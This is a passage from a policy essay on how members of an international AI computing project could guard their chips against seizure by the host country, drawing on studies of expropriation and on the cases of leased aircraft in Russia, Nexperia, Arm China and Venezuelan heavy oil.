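Yearly instalments protect each member by keeping future deliveries valuable to the host, but they slow the project. If members delivered 45 worth of chips a year from the beginning instead of 150 at once, the project would have 30 per cent of its planned computing power in the first year, 51 per cent in the second and 66 per cent in the third. That would probably be too slow for a project that hoped to overtake private companies.

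Belfield's plan suggests a compromise in which the project would sell or transfer its old chips to licensed organisations in the member countries when a new generation arrives. At a depreciation rate of 30 per cent a year, two-year-old chips retain 49 per cent of their value. Members would recover some of their investment and the host would have less to seize, but the project would have to ship and reinstall thousands of machines each time.

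Members could also lease their chips to the project instead of selling them. A member that sells its fifth of the fleet gets 30 on delivery. If the host later locks the others out, the seller has lost no hardware and has little reason to stop selling. A member that leases the same chips gets about 13 a year and still owns them, so it would lose its own hardware in a seizure. It could then threaten to sue anyone who buys the seized chips, as the oil consortium threatened buyers of Iraqi oil.

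But leased chips sit in the host's building just as sold ones do, and the owner now has up to 30 at risk. If a member joined a suspension, the host could threaten to take that member's chips next. A project that could not be sure of renewing its leases would also find it harder to plan long training runs.

A remote switch for each member's own chips would solve the replacement problem more directly, because the injured member would not have to rely on the other members' loyalty. If it could disable its chips as soon as the host seized them, the host would have only the 280 from the other members' chips. Even if the others immediately replaced every missing chip on the usual terms, the host would only get back to 350.

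But a member that switched off its fifth during a large training run could stop everyone's work. The host would have to trust five governments not to do this in an unrelated dispute. Bostrom's group switch avoids that danger, but it works only if enough countries are willing to act for the victim, and they would again be tempted to stay on good terms with the host.

A host might also find a way around any switch before it seized the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement between rival states to build restrictions into their chips. If one state had secretly learned to disable the restrictions, it could build a lead while the other worked out how to do the same. A host that housed the machines would have plenty of time to experiment.

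A duty on all members to suspend supply would cost less to set up, because it needs no special hardware, and it would not slow the project in normal years. But to defend a partner that had lost chips worth 30, the other four would have to risk 120 worth of their own. Once they had all stopped deliveries, the host would do better to seize everything than to let the fleet run down under the old agreement. The members would therefore have to offer to resume supply if the host returned what it took.

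They would also be wise to resume slowly, since small deliveries at first would limit what a host could take a second time. Genoa lifted an embargo on the Persian city of Tabriz in 1344 after its ruler promised to repay the merchants he had robbed. According to *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, Genoese traders flocked back and suffered more robberies and many killings.

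Members would also need to agree on what counts as a seizure. A host that cancels one partner's log-ins may call it a security measure, and a mistaken suspension would reduce every member's output. Medieval traders had similar disputes over facts. Flemish wool merchants who agreed in 1261 to boycott dishonest English sellers appointed one man in each of their cities to judge complaints. When Bruges settled with the Hansa in 1360, the two sides wrote out the merchants' privileges in great detail. An AI project could appoint inspectors whom the host could not dismiss.

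Requiring every member to approve a suspension would reassure the host, but it would let one reluctant country block the suspension. Similarly, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that if an agreement to restrict AI could end only once a particular state had joined a shared project, that state would have considerable influence over whether the restrictions stayed in force. A majority vote of the members other than the host and the victim would be harder to block, though the host could still try to offer members cheap computing time in exchange for their votes.

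Members that supply no chips or chipmaking equipment have reason to be uneasy about all these arrangements. In Forethought's plan, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand qualify as founders because they already share secrets with the United States, not because chipmaking depends on them. If the host locked one of them out, that member would depend on the Dutch, Japanese, South Koreans and Germans to give up sales on its behalf. If those suppliers suspended deliveries over a dispute that didn't involve that member, it would still lose computing power.

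Members' money gives them little leverage once they have paid it, and their researchers may matter less as AI takes over more research. Belfield points to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Britain and Canada gave it research and some scientists, but the United States excluded them from its decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war.

Such members could ask for a duty to suspend that covers any lock-out, even one that involves no chips, and could offer to compensate suppliers for chips the host took in retaliation. They could also hold part of the encrypted weights. Forethought would require two-thirds of the founding members to agree before anyone could decrypt them, but a host that kept a readable copy after an approved use would no longer need their consent. A data centre on their own soil would be harder for the host to take away,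 but each additional site slows training and gives another country something to seize.

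## What happened when assets that needed outside supply were seized

No government is known to have seized a large AI data centre, so the closest evidence comes from other industries. Researchers have compared hundreds of foreign investments to see whether advanced technology protects them. A few well-known disputes show what happened to aircraft, chip factories and oil projects after their owners or suppliers withdrew.

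### Technology and bargaining power in manufacturing

Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, asked whether foreign manufacturers lose bargaining power over time, as the mining companies Vernon described had. He started with 203 large American companies that made at least a fifth of their sales abroad, then removed oil and mining companies, conglomerates and heavy exporters, which left data on 563 subsidiaries in 49 developing countries.

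Kobrin measured the outcome of each bargain by the share of the subsidiary that the American parent owned. Many host governments wanted local owners, so a parent that kept full ownership had probably been in a strong bargaining position. In one survey he cited, 57 per cent of companies with joint ventures in developing countries gave government pressure as a reason for sharing ownership, while 38 per cent mentioned the partner's skills.

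He then looked for what might explain the differences. The company factors he considered were its industry's research spending and how closely its foreign plants depended on one another, which he measured by the share of the parent's exports that went to its own affiliates. The host country factors included market size and legal limits on foreign ownership.

Bargaining power explained who owned what, but manufacturers did not steadily lose it as mining and oil companies did. Kobrin concluded that power may shift to the host country where technology is mature and plants produce mostly for the local market. Where technology keeps changing and production is spread across countries, the company loses power very slowly and may even gain it. Research spending mattered more than integration across countries, though the two tended to go together.

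American companies also kept nearly all their research at home. In 1982 they spent $37.6 billion on research by or for the parent companies in the United States and $260 million on research by or for their subsidiaries in developing countries, or about $145 for every dollar spent on the subsidiaries. A host country that seized a computer factory therefore got very little of the research that would produce the next computer. Likewise, a country that seized a data centre that only runs models would get very little of the research that would produce the next model.

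Kobrin recognised that ownership is a rough measure. A 60 per cent stake is a poor result for a company that wanted all of a subsidiary, but a good one for a company that wanted 66 per cent. An ownership figure also would not show that a host had doubled the electricity price for a data centre the company fully owns. Kobrin's study compared subsidiaries with each other rather than following them for decades, so his conclusion about how slowly the bargain obsolesces is partly an inference.

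Technology can protect companies even in oil. Kobrin noted that oil companies regained some of their power when drilling moved to deep and difficult waters, because host countries again needed skills they lacked.

### Which industries governments seize first

*Expropriation risk and technology* (Opp, 2012) turned this idea into a formal model. In countries with weak courts, a company's property is safe to the extent that the company can use it better than the government could. This advantage varies by industry, so the model predicts a "pecking-order" in which governments first seize the industries where it is smallest.

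Opp finds that a government can become worse off by becoming more competent. In the chip example, at a price of 200, the contributor can give the host at most 18 per cent of the output. That is enough for a host that can neither run nor sell the chips, because it needs only 10 per cent. If the host learns to run them as well as the contributor, it needs at least 27 per cent. The contributor can no longer make a safe offer, so it does not build, and the host gets nothing.

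A company's lead in expertise can shrink quickly. Algeria's oil industry had 9 Algerian managers and engineers at independence in 1962 and 970 in 1971, when the government took majority control of the French oil companies there. The industry still employed 381 foreigners in such jobs, so the government acted before it could do without them.

Later data broadly fit the pecking order. Hajzler and Rosborough (2016), in *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation*, counted 162 acts of expropriation in 44 developing countries between 1990 and 2014. Resource industries, mostly mining and petroleum, accounted for 44 per cent and public utilities for 11 per cent. Both figures are higher than those industries' shares of developing countries' economies. But manufacturing accounted for about a quarter of recorded acts from 1922 to 2006.

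The pattern has other possible explanations. Seizures of resource companies rise and fall with mineral and energy prices, as Duncan also found. Hajzler and Rosborough add that officials negotiate mining and utility contracts directly, which gives them more opportunities to take bribes. A later government may then cancel the deal as corrupt or exploitative. In their data, weak legal protection for investors was associated with more seizures only in countries with above-average corruption.

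Their explanation also applies to the minimum host share. A company that bribes officials to accept a low share for the country saves money at first, but it gives the next government more to gain from seizing the project and a popular reason to do it. AI companies that negotiate in secret with a few powerful people run the same risk.

The strongest evidence against the idea that hard-to-run technology protects companies from seizure comes from Picht and Stüven (1991), in *Expropriation of foreign direct investments*. They tested whether governments choose which companies to seize by weighing the costs and benefits to the country, including how hard each company's technology would be to run, and found no sign that they do. Governments were more likely to seize foreign companies when the economy was doing badly, and technology that made a seizure costly for the host gave companies little protection.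 Picht and Stüven suspected that some governments did not know what they could run, or overestimated it.

Picht and Stüven studied seizures, while Kobrin studied ownership shares, so both may be right. Advanced technology can help a company get good terms from a government that wants growth, but it gives the company much less protection from a government in trouble that wants someone to blame.

### Four disputes

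These studies contain little about what happens after the supplier withdraws and somebody has to keep the asset running. The four disputes in the next table differ in who took control and how much outside supply stopped.

| Dispute | Assets taken | Supplies that stopped | What happened to output | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, from 2022 | Over 400 leased aircraft | Parts and technical support | Passenger numbers recovered within two years | Russian airlines |
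| Nexperia, from 2025 | Control of a chipmaker's headquarters | Wafers for its Chinese plants | The Chinese plants made fewer chips for most of a year | Mainly competitors |
| Arm China, 2020–2022 | Control of a joint venture | Probably little | Sales continued | The dismissed chief executive, for a time |
| Venezuela, 2007 | Control of four heavy-oil projects | Two companies' money and expertise | National output held up for about eight years | The government, at first |

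### Leased aircraft in Russia

Russia's airlines relied on Boeing and Airbus aircraft, many of which they leased from foreign companies. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union ordered lessors to end their Russian leases by 28 March, and Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support. Russia banned the leased aircraft from leaving the country and let its airlines register them there. Russia kept more than 400, worth about $10 billion.

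Western suppliers had already withdrawn when Russia decided to keep the aircraft, and returning them would not have ended the sanctions, so the threat to stop supplies could not deter the seizure. Russia, like Sri Lanka after it lost American aid, had little more to lose. A government that cuts off chips to punish a host for something other than seizing them should expect the host to keep the chips it already has.

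The aircraft kept flying longer than many people expected. Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and 112 million in 2024. These totals include passengers on aircraft the airlines owned, and the loss of foreign routes caused part of the fall in 2022. Mechanics took parts from idle aircraft, and dealers in countries such as Turkey and the UAE supplied more parts. Customs records show that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023.

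The newest aircraft were the hardest to keep in service. By autumn 2024, about half of Russia's 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets were out of service, largely because airlines could not get their advanced engines overhauled. Older models, whose engines Russian mechanics knew well, were easier to maintain.

The owners lost heavily at first. AerCap, the largest lessor, had 113 aircraft and 11 engines stuck in Russia and took a $2.7 billion charge. It later recovered part of the money, including $645 million in 2023 from a Russian insurer for 17 aircraft and 5 engines that Aeroflot's group had leased. In June 2025 a London court ruled that insurers who had covered war risks must pay for many of the other aircraft, including about $1 billion to AerCap. Russian airlines kept the aircraft, and Western insurers bore much of the cost.

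Russia's experience is encouraging for a host that wants AI for its own ministries, because the host could also strip some machines for parts to repair others and smuggle in small components. It is less encouraging for a host that sells AI services abroad. A ten-year-old aircraft carries as many passengers as it did when new, and Russian airlines did not have to compete on domestic routes with foreign airlines flying better aircraft. A host selling AI services abroad would have to compete with providers using newer chips, and spare parts could keep its old chips running but not make them faster.

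### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese electronics group Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers buy in enormous numbers. It produces wafers, the silicon discs that hold the unfinished chips, in Hamburg and Manchester. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips, package them and test them. Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

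In September 2025 the Dutch government, citing national security, restricted Wingtech's rights over Nexperia and ordered Nexperia not to change its assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. A Dutch court suspended Wingtech's founder as Nexperia's chief executive. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. China soon eased the ban, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November, but the court's measures stayed in force.

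The Dutch headquarters had meanwhile stopped sending wafers to China. *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (Ren, 2026), a Chinese state media report, quotes the Chinese unit's chief executive, John Chang, as saying that the unit also lost access to the headquarters' data. The unit had orders and customers but no material to process.

The Chinese unit separated from headquarters and began looking for wafers from other sources in the last months of 2025. By the end of March 2026 it was working with Chinese manufacturers on 12-inch wafers, which hold more than twice as many chips as 8-inch ones. The 12-inch wafers reached "risk production", an early stage before a factory has fully proved its process, in July and August. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) reports that the unit then had complete Chinese supply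 chains for two types of chip. In September it expected to have complete chains for all three of its main product lines by the end of the year.

These claims come from a company that wants to reassure its customers, but its own figures suggest that the cut-off hurt the business. It reported shipping more than 40 billion chips in eleven months. Nexperia as a whole used to ship over 100 billion a year, so the Dongguan plant alone would normally have shipped about 64 billion in that time. By this rough estimate, Chinese output fell by more than a third, even though the plant already had wafers in stock. Industry insiders told Yicai Global that rival manufacturers had probably taken some of its customers.

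Nexperia's Dutch side lost the use of the plant that had handled most of its shipments. It also could not get financial information about the Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Dutch company sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion and won an order protecting its intellectual property in the European Union. Nexperia accuses the defendants of building a separate supply chain in China to compete with it, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

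Wingtech denies this and is seeking 8 billion yuan ($1.12 billion) in damages from Nexperia (Zhang, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). By mid-November 2026, when the Dutch court imposed new restrictions, Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70 per cent that year (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). More than a year after the intervention, neither government had obtained a working company, and competitors looked like the clearest winners.

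The Chinese unit found a substitute in about eleven months because many factories can make simple chips. Kobrin thought this kind of mature technology gave companies little protection. A host that lost Nvidia's chips would have far fewer alternative suppliers. Even so, the cut-off gave the Chinese unit a strong reason to replace its supplier permanently, and it would need the headquarters' wafers much less if they were offered again.

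Nexperia also shows a risk of dividing a project between countries. Its two halves did different jobs, whereas either half of Forethought's divided project could run alone. Neither side could therefore take a complete business, so a seizure was less rewarding, but each government could stop the half in the other country from working.

### Arm's joint venture in China

Arm, a British company, designs the processors in almost all smartphones and licenses the designs to chipmakers. In 2018 it sold 51 per cent of its Chinese business to local investors for $775 million. The joint venture, Arm China, received the right to license Arm's designs to Chinese customers and developed its own products.

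In June 2020 Arm China's board voted seven to one to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest. Wu refused to leave. Arm and its main Chinese partner together had the votes to dismiss him, but they could not make him go because he was still the company's registered legal representative and held its official seal, which a Chinese company needs to sign contracts and deal with banks and government offices.

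Wu stayed in control for almost two years. The board's decision took effect only in April 2022, when officials in Shenzhen accepted it after long negotiations and registered a new legal representative. The board's chosen managers then took over. At the time, Arm's owner, the Japanese group SoftBank, was preparing to take Arm public and badly needed to settle the matter.

Arm could threaten to withhold new designs, since Chinese customers wanted each new generation. An analyst reported in 2021 that Arm had stopped giving new designs to the joint venture, Arm China, but Arm continued to do business with it. Arm China brought in about a fifth of Arm's revenue during the dispute. Cutting it off completely would have punished Wu, but Arm would have lost that income and Chinese chipmakers would have looked for alternatives.

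This is the supplier's dilemma described by Schnitzer and by Thomas and Worrall. Wu had less reason to fear that Arm would cut off supplies, because Arm would have suffered badly too. Nvidia, or an AI developer with many customers in the host country, could be in the same position after a dispute over control. When Arm sold shares in 2023, it still had not regained full control of Arm China. It warned investors that Arm China, the source of 24 per cent of its revenue, operated independently of it.

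An AI project has equivalents of the company seal, such as administrators' passwords, the keys that decrypt model weights and the authority to sign for deliveries. A member that owns half a project but holds none of these may have to ask the host's courts for help. The comparison is limited because Wu was a manager fighting shareholders, while the host is a government. Wu also couldn't stop Arm from developing new designs in Britain, whereas a host that seized an AI project's research centre might interrupt work on the project's next model.

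### Heavy oil in Venezuela

The oil in Venezuela's Orinoco Belt is almost as thick as tar. In the 1990s six foreign companies joined the state oil company, PDVSA, in four projects to extract it and turn it into lighter oil that ordinary refineries could use. The projects could produce about 600,000 barrels a day. They needed continuing investment because output from the wells falls quickly without new drilling, and the processing plants need regular, expensive maintenance.

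Venezuela had attracted the companies with a royalty of only 1 per cent. As oil prices rose, the government raised the royalty to 16.67 per cent in 2004, and from 2006 it took a third of the oil's value. The companies kept producing. In 2007 President Hugo Chávez ordered them to give PDVSA at least 60 per cent of each project and control of operations. Chevron, BP, Total and Statoil accepted, while ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused and lost their stakes.

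The gradual increases followed the pattern Vernon described, even though the projects needed fresh investment. The companies had already sunk money into wells, pipelines and processing plants, much as an AI company sinks money into its site.

When ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips left, the other four companies stayed, which weakened the effect of the withdrawal. Chinese and Russian companies also invested in Venezuelan oil over the following years. Chávez could therefore take everything from two partners and larger stakes from the others without losing all outside help. An AI project with several members has the same weakness if the remaining members replace what the departing ones supplied.

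For some years the government seemed to do well. Oil prices reached a record in 2008, and Venezuela still produced about 2.4 million barrels a day in 2015, according to OPEC's estimates. Output then fell to about half a million in 2020. American sanctions sped up the collapse, but output had already been falling for more than a year before the first financial sanctions of August 2017. PDVSA had too little money for maintenance and owed large sums to the companies that serviced its wells. It had also dismissed about 18,000 employees, including many of its most experienced engineers, after a strike in 2002 and 2003.

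Eight years is a long time for a government that expects to face elections or a coup, and about twice the life of a fleet of chips in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model. A seized AI fleet that lost 30 per cent of its output each year would produce only 6 per cent of its original output after eight years. Venezuela's experience is therefore no reason for a government to expect a seized data centre to earn money for as long as an oilfield.

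In 2019 an international tribunal ordered Venezuela to pay ConocoPhillips about $8.7 billion for the seizure, and a review committee upheld the award in January 2025. Venezuela had paid only a small part, but in November 2025 an American judge approved the sale of the parent company of Citgo, PDVSA's US refining business, to pay creditors including ConocoPhillips. The Gulf states have far larger investments abroad that courts or governments might freeze, so seizing a data centre could cost them much more than its chips were worth.

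A supplier may also stay away for many years after a seizure. Venezuela nationalised the assets of ExxonMobil's predecessor in 1976, and the company came back in the 1990s, about twenty years later. In January 2026, after American forces had captured President Nicolás Maduro, President Trump urged oil companies to invest in Venezuela again. Chevron had never left, but ExxonMobil's chief executive called the country "uninvestable" under its existing laws, more than eighteen years after the second seizure.

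Both times, ExxonMobil stayed away longer than the roughly twelve years needed to deter a seizure in the chip example, which suggests that some companies would carry out a threat to stay away. But to be deterred, the host must expect *every* important supplier to stay away, and Chevron gave Chávez no reason to expect that.

### Seizures that did not happen

These four disputes cannot show how often the need for outside supply prevents a seizure. Suppose a hundred governments host foreign data centres, and fear of losing new chips restrains 95 of them. The other five seize the centres because they have another supplier, misjudge their own abilities or do not care about losing the chips. A researcher who studied only those five would conclude that the threat of losing supply never worked, although it restrained the other 95.

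Cases in which the need for outside supply deterred a seizure are hard to count, because governments rarely announce that they have decided against one. If a data centre has not been seized, the reason may be that the host government needs new chips, has good relations with Washington or never wanted the data centre. In the table by sector, a low number of seizures in advanced industries could partly reflect a lack of factories to seize, since companies with valuable technology may avoid the countries most likely to seize it.

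Comparing assets within one country helps a little, because the government is the same. In Venezuela, Chávez took control of all four heavy-oil projects, including those whose owners offered to cooperate, so the companies' expertise did not prevent the takeover. It may have helped Chevron and the others keep minority stakes. In Russia, the government kept even the aircraft that needed the most advanced outside support, which were the first to stop flying.

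Governments can also accept an economic loss for political reasons, which a calculation based only on income would leave out. The Dutch government intervened at Nexperia to protect a supply of chips and know-how that it considered important to Europe, not to make a profit. Russia wanted to keep a huge country connected by air during a war.

The chip example can include political motives as an extra value that the host places on control. Seizing the fleet brings the host 270, and the contributor's best offer is worth 380. If the host values control for political reasons at more than the difference of 110, which is only slightly more than one year's output, even the best offer will not prevent a seizure. A government that believes its security depends on AI may value control at more than that.
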